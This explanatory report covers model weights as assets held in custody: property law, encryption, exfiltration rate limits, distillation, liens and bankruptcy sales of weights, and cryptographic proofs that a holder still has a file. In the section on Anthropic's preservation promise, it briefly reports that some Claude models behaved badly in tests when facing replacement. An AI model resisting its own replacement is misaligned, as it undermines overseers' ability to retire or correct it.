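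Of the 35 respondents on this point, 20 agreed with the Commission's provisional view. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London argued that modern access controls do let one person have exclusive use of a file. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that drafts model commercial laws, also treats password-protected Word and Excel files as controllable records, but adds that this may make little practical difference.

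The Commission's approach suits model weights better. Access controls protect a lab against strangers, but a cloud company that runs the model already has access. The lab's ability to exclude everyone else is therefore weak evidence of what that company can do.

The Law Commission's *Digital Assets* (2025), a summary of its report, explains that the classification matters because property rights bind everyone, while a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. A lab's contract with a cloud company doesn't bind a competitor that buys a copy of the weights from the company's engineer, so the lab needs some other claim against the competitor. The lab can own a physical drive, which is rivalrous. If OpenAI kept ownership of the drives it took to Los Alamos, it could ask for them back, but their return wouldn't show whether anyone had copied the files on them.

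The UK Parliament acted on the Law Commission's main recommendation by passing the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: physical things, and rights that a person can enforce in court, such as debts. A bitcoin is neither, but under the Act, that alone doesn't prevent it from being property. The Act has applied in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 2 December 2025. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* describes it as removing a lingering uncertainty in the case law.

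The Act doesn't list what qualifies or mention rivalry, so it leaves open whether weights are property. Courts will probably keep treating weights as information unless someone makes a weights file that only one party can use at a time.

### Encrypted weights whose key is elsewhere

Encryption partly addresses the problem of free copying. If an escrow agent stores a lab's encrypted weights and only the lab has the key, the agent can copy the file but can't run the model.

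American law gives some recognition to a lab that encrypts its data and keeps the sole power to decrypt it. According to the official comments that the Maine Legislature reprints, someone who can see only the "indecipherable jumble" of an encrypted record can't retrieve it in the legal sense. A person with the exclusive power to decrypt the record meets the requirement to be able to keep others out.

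Transfer is still a problem, because a lab that gives a buyer the key can also keep a copy. With coins, the buyer would insist on moving them to a new address, which the old key doesn't control. Re-encrypting the weights with a new key doesn't have the same effect, because anyone who kept the old file and key can still decrypt the weights.

Splitting the key protects model weights less than it protects coins. Suppose a lab, an escrow agent and an auditor each hold one share, and any two shares can decrypt the file. If the shares controlled coins, every payment would need two approvals. With weights, two of the parties have to cooperate only once, because anyone with access to the decrypted file can copy it and never need the shares again.

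Encryption therefore restores much of the analogy for escrow and backups, where nobody normally has to read the file. The parties can guard the key, as a crypto custodian does, and ignore how many encrypted copies exist. Encryption helps much less when a cloud company runs the model, because its machines have to decrypt the weights to use them. The company could then copy the weights unless the hardware prevented it.

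Encryption also brings back a risk from crypto custody. If the lab loses its only key, it can't open any of the 400 copies, just as Prime Trust couldn't access the ether in its 98f wallet. The lab can leave a spare key with someone else, but that person might then help a thief open the file.

### Files too large to move unnoticed

Weights are much larger than keys, so copying them takes time. The table shows how long it would take to send DeepSeek's V4-Pro over an otherwise idle connection, as published and at two bytes per parameter.

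| Speed of connection | 865 gigabytes | 3.2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 8 days | 30 days |
| 1 gigabit a second | 1.9 hours | 7.1 hours |
| 10 gigabits a second | 12 minutes | 43 minutes |

A fast connection offers little protection, but a holder can limit how quickly data leaves the machines that contain the weights. Answers are small enough that the model can still serve many users under such a limit. If a typical answer takes up 4 kilobytes, 10 megabits a second leaves room for about 300 answers a second. At that rate, a thief would need over a week to send out even the smaller file, and someone might notice in that time.

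This restores something like a withdrawal limit, which may protect weights even better than it protects coins. A thief who steals 60% of an exchange's coins has 60% of their value, but 60% of a model's weights will probably not run. Stopping the transfer partway could therefore prevent almost all of the loss. The incomplete weights in the Fireworks breach may have been worth little by themselves, although a thief could keep them and try to get the rest later.

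The limit applies only to the network, so an engineer can still carry a drive out of the building. The holder also sets the limit and has good reasons to lift it, such as moving a model to another data centre. It protects against intruders and perhaps a single dishonest employee, but not against a company that decides to copy the weights itself.

It also does little to protect smaller files. When a customer fine-tunes a public model, the changes may fit in a one-gigabyte file, which would take 13 minutes to transfer under the same limit. A few megabytes of evaluation results would take seconds.

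### Openly released weights

If a lab has released its weights under a licence that lets anyone copy them, the platform that hosts them can't breach the lab's trust by making another copy. The fourth premise is still true in this case, but it does the lab no harm.

If the lab publishes a hash of the weights, users can check that the platform still has the right file. The duty to keep the asset intact carries over from coins, but restrictions on what the holder does with it have no purpose here.

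An open release is as hard to reverse as a leak. If DeepSeek deleted V4-Pro from Hugging Face, everyone who had downloaded it could keep using it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the risks of such models. The public bears those risks whether the developer or a thief published the weights, though the developer can complain only about the theft.

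The damage from a leak of a closed model also depends on how capable open models are. CBS News mentions researchers who think China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States. If open models are nearly as capable as the leaked one, the leak gives a malicious user little that they couldn't already download. The lab may still lose customers to whoever has the copy.

### Distillation

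In distillation, a developer sends one model, called the teacher, a large number of questions, perhaps about programming or mathematics, saves the answers, and trains another model, called the student, to give similar ones. Labs distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but their terms of service generally forbid customers from distilling them to build a competitor.

Collecting a teacher model's answers to train a student model can cost little compared with training the teacher. If a competitor collects a million answers of 1,000 tokens each at $10 per million tokens, it gets a billion tokens for $10,000. At four bytes per token, they take up 4 gigabytes, less than 0.5% of the size of V4-Pro. The competitor still has to pay to train the student, which learns mainly what the questions covered, so the competitor gets less than it would by stealing the weights.

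In September 2026, American security agencies warned that six Chinese companies had carried out distillation attacks on an industrial scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as the targets.

Unauthorised distillation is diversion, because the competitor uses the model in a way the owner hasn't allowed. It doesn't involve copying a file, so neither counting a cloud company's copies nor keeping a perfect record of every copy made would reveal it. Encryption doesn't help either, because the model has to answer in readable text. Treating weights as property wouldn't help, because the competitor's model learns from information in the answers, and English law doesn't treat pure information as property.

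The one distilling the model will often be a customer, in which case the company holding the weights has broken no duty by answering its questions. The holder could also distil the model itself, with advantages that customers lack. It can question the model without paying the lab, save the answers the model gives other people, and see the probabilities of words the model didn't choose, which are useful for training a student model.

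The crypto analogy partly holds for chip time, because a chip that is busy with one request can't use the same capacity for another. An auditor could therefore compare the work a holder's chips did with the number of answers the holder reported to the lab. If the chips did enough work for 600 million answers and the holder reported 500 million, it would have to account for the other 100 million. Some of the gap might be testing or waste, so only a large gap would be suspicious.

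This comparison can't catch a competitor that pays for its answers, because those answers appear in the records like any others. Someone has to notice suspicious patterns in the questions, such as thousands of new accounts working through the same list of mathematics problems. On a service like Amazon Bedrock, where the lab can't access the account that runs its model, the lab may have to rely on the cloud company to look for these patterns.

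## Can lenders or a bankruptcy court take model weights and training data?

A lab that borrows money can give its lender a claim on its model weights, and if the lab goes bankrupt, a court can approve the sale of the weights to someone else. Both can happen without anyone breaking a custody rule.

American courts have hardly dealt with disputes over model weights or training data. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) finds virtually no bankruptcies that show how judges will treat AI assets. The bankruptcy of Builder.ai, a start-up that filed in June 2025, settled little because it was mostly about alleged fraud and exaggerated claims of AI ability. Most answers therefore come from general rules for software and other intangible property.

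### How a lender gets a claim on weights

Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most American loans secured by property other than land and buildings. The borrower signs a security agreement that describes the collateral, and the lender provides the money. The lender then files a short public notice, usually in the state where the borrower is incorporated, so that other lenders can learn of its claim to the collateral. The first lender to file generally gets paid first. If a lender doesn't file, a bankruptcy trustee can normally cancel its claim to the collateral.

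Article 9 sorts collateral into categories. Some non-physical property, such as bank accounts and shares, has its own category. The rest falls under "general intangibles", which includes software and most intellectual property. A security agreement can't describe the collateral as "all assets", but it can list every category, including "all general intangibles, now owned or later acquired". The public notice can say "all assets". A lien is a claim on property as security for a debt, and lawyers call one this broad a blanket lien.

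A blanket lien covers a lab's rights in its weights, including those of models it trains later, even if neither document mentions a model. The notice is public, but it may not show whether the lender considered the weights. According to the *Model Intellectual Property Security Agreement* (2016), a report by an American Bar Association task force, nearly all loans made by groups of lenders include the borrower's intellectual property as collateral, often without the lenders relying on its value.

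Courts have required lenders to record claims on registered copyrights with the US Copyright Office. Model weights may not qualify for copyright, since a training process sets the numbers rather than a human author, so a cautious lender would file with both the Copyright Office and the state.

### What AI companies have pledged

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, borrowed $5 billion in June 2025 through $2 billion in loans and $3 billion in notes. Amodeo and Wagner (2025) reported the start of the sale in *Musk's xAI selling $5 billion in debt through Morgan Stanley*. In *xAI $2 billion term loan facility*, Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the lead lenders, describes the loans as "senior secured first-lien", which means those lenders have first claim on the collateral. The notes were also secured and paid 12.5% interest, according to the firm's *xAI $3 billion senior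 secured notes offering*.

It is unclear whether the collateral included Grok's weights. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. The description of the debt in SpaceX's prospectus, the *S-1/A*, names the subsidiaries that guaranteed repayment but lists no collateral. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, writes that the lenders could take over Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, and rent it out until they were repaid. SpaceX's description doesn't mention that right. An ordinary blanket lien would have covered the weights, but a lien on the data centre alone would not.

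The social network X, part of the same group, had pledged more. Its lenders had a first claim on "substantially all of the assets" of X and its subsidiaries, which had a book value of $42.1 billion at the end of 2025. X earns money by licensing its data, so the lien probably covered whatever rights it had in a very large collection of posts. This is the best-documented pledge of training data by an AI company's group, although the lenders were presumably interested in the whole business.

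SpaceX repaid the debts of both companies in March 2026 with a $20 billion short-term loan, so any lien on Grok's weights under the 2025 debt should have ended then. *SpaceX kicks off its debut investment-grade bond sale* (Dina, 2026) reports that SpaceX began selling at least $20 billion of investment-grade bonds in June. Companies with good credit can usually borrow without collateral, so liens on weights are likely to be most common at weaker labs, which are also the most likely to default.

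AI companies have pledged chips much more openly. McNulty describes a plan in which a separate company would raise $7.5 billion from investors and $12.5 billion from lenders, buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI for five years. The lenders' collateral would be the chips, not xAI's other assets. SpaceX's $43 billion chip deal of November 2026 is similar. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) reports that lenders worry SpaceX could send the chips into orbit, where nobody could repossess them. A lender with a claim on weights would worry less about where one copy went than about whether anyone else had another.

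### When the holder is the borrower

A borrower can pledge only the rights it has. A cloud company normally has a licence to run a lab's model but doesn't own the weights, so its lender can get only a claim on that licence. Article 9 allows this claim even if the licence forbids it, but in that case the lender can't use the weights or require the lab to deal with the lender.

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic under terms that leave Anthropic the owner of its models and data. If SpaceX defaulted on its debts, its lenders would not gain the right to run Claude.

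Owners of weights are better protected against lenders than owners of coins. A lender that takes control of coins can end up with a stronger claim to them than their owner, but this requires exclusive control, which a lender can't get over an ordinary weights file.

The lender may still end up with the files if it repossesses the servers, because disks keep their contents when the power goes off. The lab would have the right to demand that the lender erase the files, but the lab would be safer if it had encrypted the disks and kept the key somewhere else.

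Segregation rules protect only customers' property, so they don't stop a lab from pledging its own weights. In the same way, Celsius could pledge coins once its customers had signed over title to them.

### From default to a court sale

If a lab misses its payments, Article 9 lets the lender seize the collateral without going to court, as long as the lender doesn't breach the peace. The lender can then sell the collateral in a commercially reasonable way. A lender can tow away a lorry without the borrower's help, but it needs a password to copy model weights, so it depends on the lab, the cloud company or a court order.

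The lender would sell the lab's legal rights along with a copy of the file. The lab would have to stop using its own copies, though the buyer couldn't be sure the lab had deleted them all. Bidders would also want to try the model first. The lender could let them send questions to the model instead of giving each bidder a copy, which would destroy the secrecy they were paying for. Lenders often avoid some of these problems by also taking a claim on the shares of the company that owns the asset. Selling the shares changes who controls the company, and the weights stay where they are.

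A lab would probably file for bankruptcy before a foreclosure sale. Filing triggers an automatic stay, which stops most creditors from collecting. The lab's managers, or a trustee if the court appoints one, can then sell assets under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code with the judge's approval.

The judge can approve a sale "free and clear" of other parties' claims on the asset if, for example, the claimant consents, the claim is genuinely disputed, or there is a legal means of making the claimant accept money instead (Jimerson Firm, *Free and Clear Does Not Mean Free of Every Obligation*, 2026). The lender's claim normally moves from the weights to the price paid for them. If nobody offers enough cash, the lender can usually bid what it is owed and take the weights in exchange for cancelling that much of the debt.

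A blanket lien generally doesn't cover property that a lab acquires or creates after it files for bankruptcy. This includes a newly trained model, unless the lender can show that the model is a product of its existing collateral. The parties would probably dispute whether the lien covers a model made by fine-tuning pledged weights.

The court can sell only what the lab owns, which may not include every part of its AI system. Morgan Lewis notes that a system can combine the company's own code and data with licensed data, software and weights. A bankrupt company often can't transfer a non-exclusive licence of intellectual property without the licensor's consent. In some parts of the country, including Delaware, it may not even be able to keep the licence.

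This rule helps a lab whose cloud provider fails, because the provider can't auction its permission to run the lab's model. But a start-up that built its product on another company's closed model may have little to sell without that company's agreement.

### What licensees can keep

A bankrupt company can reject a contract, which means it stops performing and the other side gets a claim for damages. In 1985 a federal appeals court ruled that when a bankrupt licensor rejects a licence, the licensee also loses the right to use the technology. Congress reversed that result in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code.

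Suppose a hospital runs a lab's model on its own servers, under a licence with three years left. The lab goes bankrupt and rejects the licence. The hospital can keep using the weights as they were when the bankruptcy began, for the remaining three years, if it continues to pay the agreed royalties. It can't demand repairs or newer versions. If the licence or a related escrow agreement entitles it to a copy, it can still demand one.

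A customer that uses the same model over the internet gets much less protection, because it has mainly bought a service and section 365(n) doesn't require a bankrupt lab to keep its servers running.

The section protects licences of "intellectual property", which the Code defines to include trade secrets, patents and copyrights. Weights that a lab has kept secret probably count as trade secrets. Openly released weights don't, but their users need the protection less because they already have copies and a licence.

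A free-and-clear sale could still end the hospital's licence. In the 2014 bankruptcy of the cupcake chain Crumbs Bake Shop, a New Jersey court held that such a sale did not end licensees' rights without their consent. But other courts have let sales end tenants' leases, which have similar protection, when the tenants did not object. The hospital should therefore object before the sale if the proposed order doesn't preserve its licence.

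### Keeping weights away from lenders

Outsiders might want to stop a lab from pledging its weights as collateral, for example because a lender would sell them to the highest bidder if the lab defaulted. The lab could promise not to pledge them, a separate body could own them, or the law could require official approval for every transfer.

Lenders often ask borrowers to promise not to pledge assets to anyone else. SpaceX's short-term loan of March 2026 restricts liens in this way. The promise protects the lenders, who can waive it, and it ends when SpaceX repays them. Waivers are common. SpaceX broke the terms of another credit agreement in February 2026 by taking on xAI's debts, and the banks waived the breach a month later.

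A lab could make its promise not to pledge the weights more durable by making it to a government or a charity. But if the lab broke the promise, the new lender's claim on the weights would generally still be valid. The government or charity could sue for damages, which would be hard to calculate. In bankruptcy, it would be an unsecured creditor.

A separate company or trust could own the weights and license them to the lab. Its charter could bar it from borrowing and require an independent director's consent before it files for bankruptcy. The lab's lender would then have a claim only on the licence. Chip lenders already protect themselves this way by having a separate company buy the chips, which keeps them out of reach of the AI company's other creditors.

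The arrangement can fail in several ways. If the lab transfers its weights for too little while it is insolvent, a court can undo the transfer, usually for up to two years under federal law and often four under state law. Courts can also pool the assets of companies that were run as one business, as FTX's repayment plan did. When the shopping-mall owner General Growth Properties failed in 2009, the judge allowed it to take dozens of separate, financially healthy subsidiaries into bankruptcy with it, even though it had first replaced some of their independent managers.

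A lab also trains new models every few months. Unless it transfers each one to the separate company, that company will soon own only obsolete weights while the lab pledges the current ones as collateral. The lab would still need a working copy of any weights it transferred, so the arrangement protects ownership but does little to keep the weights secret.

Radio spectrum licences are an example of an asset that can't be sold without official approval. SpaceX agreed to buy licences from the satellite company EchoStar for about $19.6 billion, and the Federal Communications Commission approved the deal on 12 May 2026. Ten days later, EchoStar transferred the licences to a trust, which will hold them until SpaceX takes over, probably in late 2027. A bankrupt owner also needs the commission's approval, so a lender can't simply seize a licence and sell it.

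The United States has no general requirement that a regulator approve transfers of model weights, although a federal committee can block some sales to foreign buyers. Such a requirement would bind lenders and buyers who had promised nothing, so it would do more than private arrangements to control who ends up with the weights. It would be harder to uphold in insolvency, because a failing lab may have cash for only a few weeks, and a regulator that rejects the only bidder could be blamed for creditors' losses and employees' lost jobs. It would also be harder to enforce than the approval rule for spectrum licences, which are worthless without the regulator's permission, because weights run just as well without it.

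### Selling training data in bankruptcy

Other people have rights in much of a lab's training data, so the lab is often closer to a custodian than an outright owner. If the lab licensed a dataset from a publisher, its lender or bankruptcy trustee can take over at most that licence. Jimerson Firm warns that contracts and privacy rules may limit how a buyer can use a database, even one acquired free of liens. Those limits could prevent the buyer from training on files it owns.

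AI has made failed companies' data more valuable. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* (2026) describes buyers who look for old workplace chats, code discussions and records of human feedback on models. People wrote much of this material without expecting a stranger to train AI on it.

Congress limited sales of personal data in 2005, partly because Toysmart, an online toy shop, had tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. Jimerson Firm's *Data Sales Under Section 363* (2026) explains the rule, which applies if a company's privacy policy prohibits passing personal information to outsiders. The company can sell the information if the sale is consistent with the policy. Otherwise the court must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman and hold a hearing before approving the sale. Under *11 U.S.C. § 363*, the judge must also find that nobody has shown the sale would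 break other laws.

Under *11 U.S.C. § 332*, the ombudsman advises the judge on matters including what consumers could lose and less harmful alternatives. The ombudsman can't veto a sale, as Spencer Fane points out. Law professor Christopher Bradley criticises the system for covering only some bankruptcies. A company whose privacy policy permits transfers can avoid the ombudsman requirement.

Much training data is also outside the rule, which protects only information that people gave a company to get a product or service for personal use. A user's saved conversations with a chatbot could qualify if they identify the user. Text copied from public websites generally would not, nor would chemistry problems written by paid experts.

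The 2025 bankruptcy of 23andMe, a genetic testing company with about 15 million customers, tested these protections. Its privacy policy had told customers that it might transfer their data in a bankruptcy. TTAM, a non-profit organisation led by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, made the winning bid of $305 million. More than 30 states and the District of Columbia initially objected to the sale, mostly over privacy, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. Many states settled or dropped their opposition. California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued to oppose the sale, but the court approved it in June 2025.

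The parties had restructured the deal so that 23andMe would move the data to a new subsidiary, which TTAM would buy. This made it harder to argue that 23andMe was handing genetic data to an outsider, since the subsidiary would keep the data when its owner changed. TTAM also promised to honour the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data.

About 1.9 million customers had asked 23andMe to delete their data by early June. This resembles a run on an exchange, except that one customer's deletion doesn't reduce what is left for others. Many of these customers mainly wanted nobody else to have their data, whereas FTX's customers wanted their property back. Deletion can't undo research that has already used the data.

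Other sales have attracted less opposition. Publishers Clearing House, known for its prize draws, itself asked for an ombudsman when it sought to sell nearly all its assets in 2025. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York approved the sale in its *Memorandum Opinion Granting Sale Motion*.

### Orders to delete a model

A regulator can sometimes have a model deleted because of the data used to build it. In a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the photo-storage company Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos, as well as the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

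Not every data violation leads to the deletion of a model. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It also agreed to destroy the files but kept its models. The judge had already ruled that training on books could be lawful and that the pirated library was the problem.

A regulator's order to delete model weights could be worse for a lender than a default, because the lender can sell the weights if the borrower stops paying, but not if the borrower has to delete them. Bankruptcy offers little protection because the automatic stay generally doesn't prevent regulators from enforcing orders that don't involve collecting money.

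A buyer also takes on some of this risk. Spencer Fane notes that a free-and-clear sale can shield the buyer from claims over what the failed company did, but not necessarily from claims over the buyer's own use of the model. It is also unresolved whether a model becomes unlawful to use if the licence for its training data ends. A lab can reduce the uncertainty by stating in each data licence what happens to the weights.

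Deletion orders can also conflict with safety research, because an order to destroy every version of a model would cover the old versions that researchers need.

### A lab fails and its cloud company has the weights

Suppose a lab files for bankruptcy in Delaware. It owes $400 million to a bank with a blanket lien and $300 million to creditors without collateral. The $300 million includes $30 million owed to a cloud company that stores three copies of the lab's weights. The lab has no copy on its own machines, but the hospital in the earlier example has a licensed copy.

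The cloud company wants to keep the weights until the lab pays. A warehouse has a legal claim on stored goods for unpaid charges, but weights aren't goods, so the cloud company has one only if its contract created it. It can't sell the weights to recover its money. It can refuse to run the model unless the lab pays for new use, although storing the weights costs it very little.

At the auction, a competitor offers $250 million in cash for the weights. The bank bids $300 million of the debt it is owed and wins without paying any cash. The lab still owes the bank $100 million and its other creditors $300 million. If the lab has $40 million of assets that the lien doesn't cover, and there are no legal fees, the bank and the other creditors each receive 10 cents on the dollar for these remaining debts, so the cloud company gets $3 million.

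The judge mostly considers whether the sale was fair and brought a good price. Section 363 doesn't require the judge to ask whether the bank will resell the model to someone who removes its safeguards. A government agency could object on those grounds, but it would need to rely on some other law.

The cloud company gives the bank one copy and deletes the other two. The hospital can keep running its copy if it pays its royalties to the bank. A publisher that licensed articles to the lab can refuse to let the bank have those articles. If the publisher also argues that the bank needs a licence to use the weights trained on them, the bank may have to settle or go to court.

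That leaves the lab's old model versions, evaluation results and incident records. The bank's lien covers them, but nobody bids for them. A trustee can abandon property that is worth too little to justify the cost of keeping it. If the trustee abandons these records and the bank doesn't want them, the cloud company may eventually close the account and delete the only copies.

The lab's promise to preserve its models wouldn't help much. In November 2025, for instance, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as it exists, which leaves open what happens to them if the company fails.

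A law requiring labs to keep incident records might work better, because it might prevent a bankruptcy trustee from abandoning the records. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* that a trustee could not abandon a site contaminated with toxic waste in violation of laws that protected the public from identified hazards. For the ruling to help here, a judge would have to accept that losing the records endangered the public in a comparable way. Someone would also have to pay to store them.

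## Can a holder prove that it still has the weights and has made no extra copy?

A duty to preserve a failed lab's old models is of little use if nobody can tell whether the cloud company has deleted them. Cryptographers worked out in 2007 how a holder can prove that it still has a large file without sending it, and the test takes little computation. A holder cannot prove that it has made no extra copy of an ordinary computer file, although several techniques make a secret copy more difficult to produce.

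### Fingerprints

A hash is a fingerprint of a weights file, so a lab can use it to check whatever the holder returns. But asking for the hash doesn't prove that the holder still has the file, because the holder could have written the hash down and deleted the weights. *PORs*, by Juels and Kaliski, starts with a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation so that the holder can't prepare the answer in advance. Before handing over the weights, the lab might choose 120 random keys and record the file's hash under each one. Every month it reveals one unused key and asks for the matching hash, which the holder can calculate only if it still has the file.

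After ten years the lab runs out of keys. Each check also requires the holder to read the whole file. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at 865 gigabytes, that takes about seven minutes at 2 gigabytes a second. This is no burden for one model, but it would be for an archive of thousands of rarely used models.

### Checking random blocks

A proof of retrievability is a cryptographic test that lets a holder show it still has a whole file without sending it. In Juels and Kaliski's version, the lab encrypts the file and inserts random check blocks at positions that only the lab knows. Encryption makes the check blocks look like the rest of the file. The lab later asks for the blocks at some of those positions. A holder that has deleted a fifth of the file will have lost about a fifth of the check blocks, so it has about a one in five chance of failing on each block the lab requests.

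The check blocks typically make up about 2% of the stored file. The lab also adds spare data for repairing damage, and together the two make the file about 15% larger. For V4-Pro, that adds 130 gigabytes, which cost roughly $3 a month to store. Each check block can be used only once, because requesting it reveals its location.

*Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes a check that avoids that limit by storing a short tag with every block. The lab calculates the tags with a secret key. For each check, it picks blocks at random, and the holder combines them and their tags into one short answer, which the lab can verify without having the blocks. A longer paper by the same researchers, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, puts the request and the answer at slightly over 1,000 bits each, whatever the size of the file. The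 lab can repeat the check as often as it likes, and a variant lets anyone verify the answer. In the researchers' tests on a 64-megabyte file, checking a sample took about 0.4 seconds, while checking all the blocks took 1.8 seconds.

The formula for catching an exchange that leaves customers out of its proof of reserves also applies here. If a fraction f of the blocks is missing or damaged, c random checks will detect the problem with probability 1 − (1 − f)^c. If 1% of the blocks are missing or damaged, 460 checks will detect it with probability 1 − 0.99^460, or about 99%.

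| Share of file damaged | 100 checks | 460 checks | 4,600 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63.4% | 99.0% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 36.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 36.9% |

The formula doesn't depend on file size, so 460 checks work as well for V4-Pro as for a much smaller model. If 0.1% of the file is damaged, one round of 460 checks finds it 37% of the time, but twelve monthly rounds find it 99.6% of the time. An exchange can omit customers who never check, but here the lab chooses the blocks to check, so the holder can't predict which blocks are safe to delete.

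Random checks are poor at finding very small damage, and Ateniese and colleagues point out that changing a single bit may make an encrypted file useless. An error-correcting code addresses this by adding enough spare data to rebuild missing parts. Suppose the code lets the lab rebuild all of V4-Pro when up to 5% is missing. If the holder loses more than that, the chance that 460 random checks all miss the damage is less than one in 17 billion. The lab has to keep the arrangement of the spare data secret, or a hostile holder could delete part of the model along with the spare data needed to rebuild it.

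None of this is worth the trouble for a few megabytes of evaluation results. The owner can simply ask for the whole file.

### What a holder can do after passing

Juels and Kaliski note that a holder can pass the test and then refuse to return the file. A cloud company in a dispute over unpaid bills might do this, and the lab would need a contract or a court order to get its weights back.

The test also doesn't show where the file is. A holder could delete its own copy and fetch the requested blocks from a cheaper storage company whenever the lab runs a check. A strict time limit on answers makes this harder, but a holder with a fast connection to the other company may still answer in time.

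A lab that pays for three backups may want proof that all three exist. If the backups are identical, a holder that kept only one can use it to pass a check on all three. *Efficient Publicly Verifiable Proofs of Data Replication and Retrievability* (Gritti and Li, 2022) describes a test that relies on each backup being different and slow to create, however many processors the holder uses. A holder that kept only one backup can't recreate the others in time to answer. The test only establishes a minimum number of copies, so a holder with three backups and a fourth copy that it intends to sell would pass.

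An encrypted file can pass every check even if nobody has the key any more. The lab should also decrypt a small part of the file from time to time, to avoid repeating Prime Trust's mistake with its 98f wallet.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its old models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep its released models, as well as any models it puts to significant internal use from then on. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives several reasons. Researchers can still learn from old models, and some users are attached to them. In tests, some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic's most speculative reason is that models may have interests of their own.

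When Anthropic retires a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use and keeps the transcript and its own analysis with the weights. It tried this on Claude Sonnet 3.6. Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other labs.

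Anthropic's promise covers finished models. It doesn't mention the intermediate versions saved during training, and it leaves out evaluation results, logs and incident records, apart from the new interviews and reports. Anthropic also describes no way for outsiders to check that it still has the files. It both owns and holds them, so no customer will discover a loss by asking for them back.

### Proof of retention

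A 2026 proposal for "proof of retention" would let outsiders check that a lab still has a model's weights. When the lab archives a model, it would publish a fingerprint of the file. It would then regularly publish a short proof that it still has a file matching that fingerprint. Anyone could verify the proof, which would reveal nothing about the weights. No new copy would leave the lab, so this would be safer than escrow in that respect. By the proposal's estimate, storing a model for thirty years, with backups, would cost about $10,000, well under 0.1% of the cost of training it.

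The lab must not choose the blocks for its own test, or it could keep only those. A public random number could determine them instead. For example, everybody can calculate one from the latest bitcoin block, and the lab can't know it beforehand.

A more serious gap is that a lab could register a file of zeros instead of the model's weights, store it, and pass every check for thirty years. The proof shows only that the stored file matches the registered fingerprint, so an outside auditor has to confirm that the fingerprint came from the real model.

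An auditor could check the weights on the lab's own machines, without taking a copy away. It would load the registered file, run several hundred prompts, and compare the answers with those from the public service. A model normally picks its words partly by chance, so the auditor would have to fix the random choices. Even then the answers wouldn't match perfectly, because different machines round numbers differently. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) repeated the answers of four open models with the random choices fixed, and 0.4% to 1.75% of the tokens differed. A file of zeros or a cheaper substitute would differ far more often.

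An auditor can best make this comparison while the public can still use the model. After the lab retires it, the auditor depends on answers saved earlier, possibly by the lab itself.

### Why no test of the file can rule out a copy

Testing the stored weights cannot show that a holder has made no extra copy. If two cloud companies store the same lab's weights and an engineer at one of them has copied the weights to a separate drive, the files in the two data centres are still identical. The company with the extra copy can therefore pass any test the other company can, by running it on the original.

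Deletion has the same problem, because a certificate from the holder can show at most that one copy of the weights is gone. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) notes that the holder of any ordinary data may have kept another copy to decrypt later.

Quantum physics offers a partial exception, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state and measuring one disturbs it. Broadbent and Islam used these properties in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) to encrypt ordinary data in quantum form. To prove deletion, the recipient measures the encrypted message and sends back the result. The measurement destroys information the recipient would need to read the message, even if it later gets the key.

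*Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) lists extensions of certified deletion to several kinds of encryption, and repeats that the guarantee is impossible for ordinary data. But the method protects a message only until someone decrypts it. To run a model, a cloud company has to decrypt the weights into ordinary data, which it can copy. The method would suit an escrow agent better, because the agent never needs to decrypt its deposit. However, the agent would have to store quantum states for years, which ordinary data centres can't do.

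For weights that a holder runs, the lab can only limit the opportunities for copying and look for signs of it.

### Giving the key only to approved chips

A machine that runs an encrypted model needs the decryption key. With hardware attestation, a lab can check a chip's signed statement about its software and protected state, and send the key only to machines it has reason to trust. The process works roughly like this:

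1. The lab gives the cloud company encrypted weights and keeps the key on its own server.
2. When the chip starts, it calculates a hash of the software it has loaded. It signs the hash and a fresh random number from the lab, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The lab checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash belongs to software it has approved. The random number shows that the statement is new.
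4. The lab sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can open.
5. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory, which the machine's administrator can't read.

The lab then only needs to know which chips have received the key, and its own server has that list. If the list names 64 chips, the readable weights should be in those 64 chips and nowhere else.

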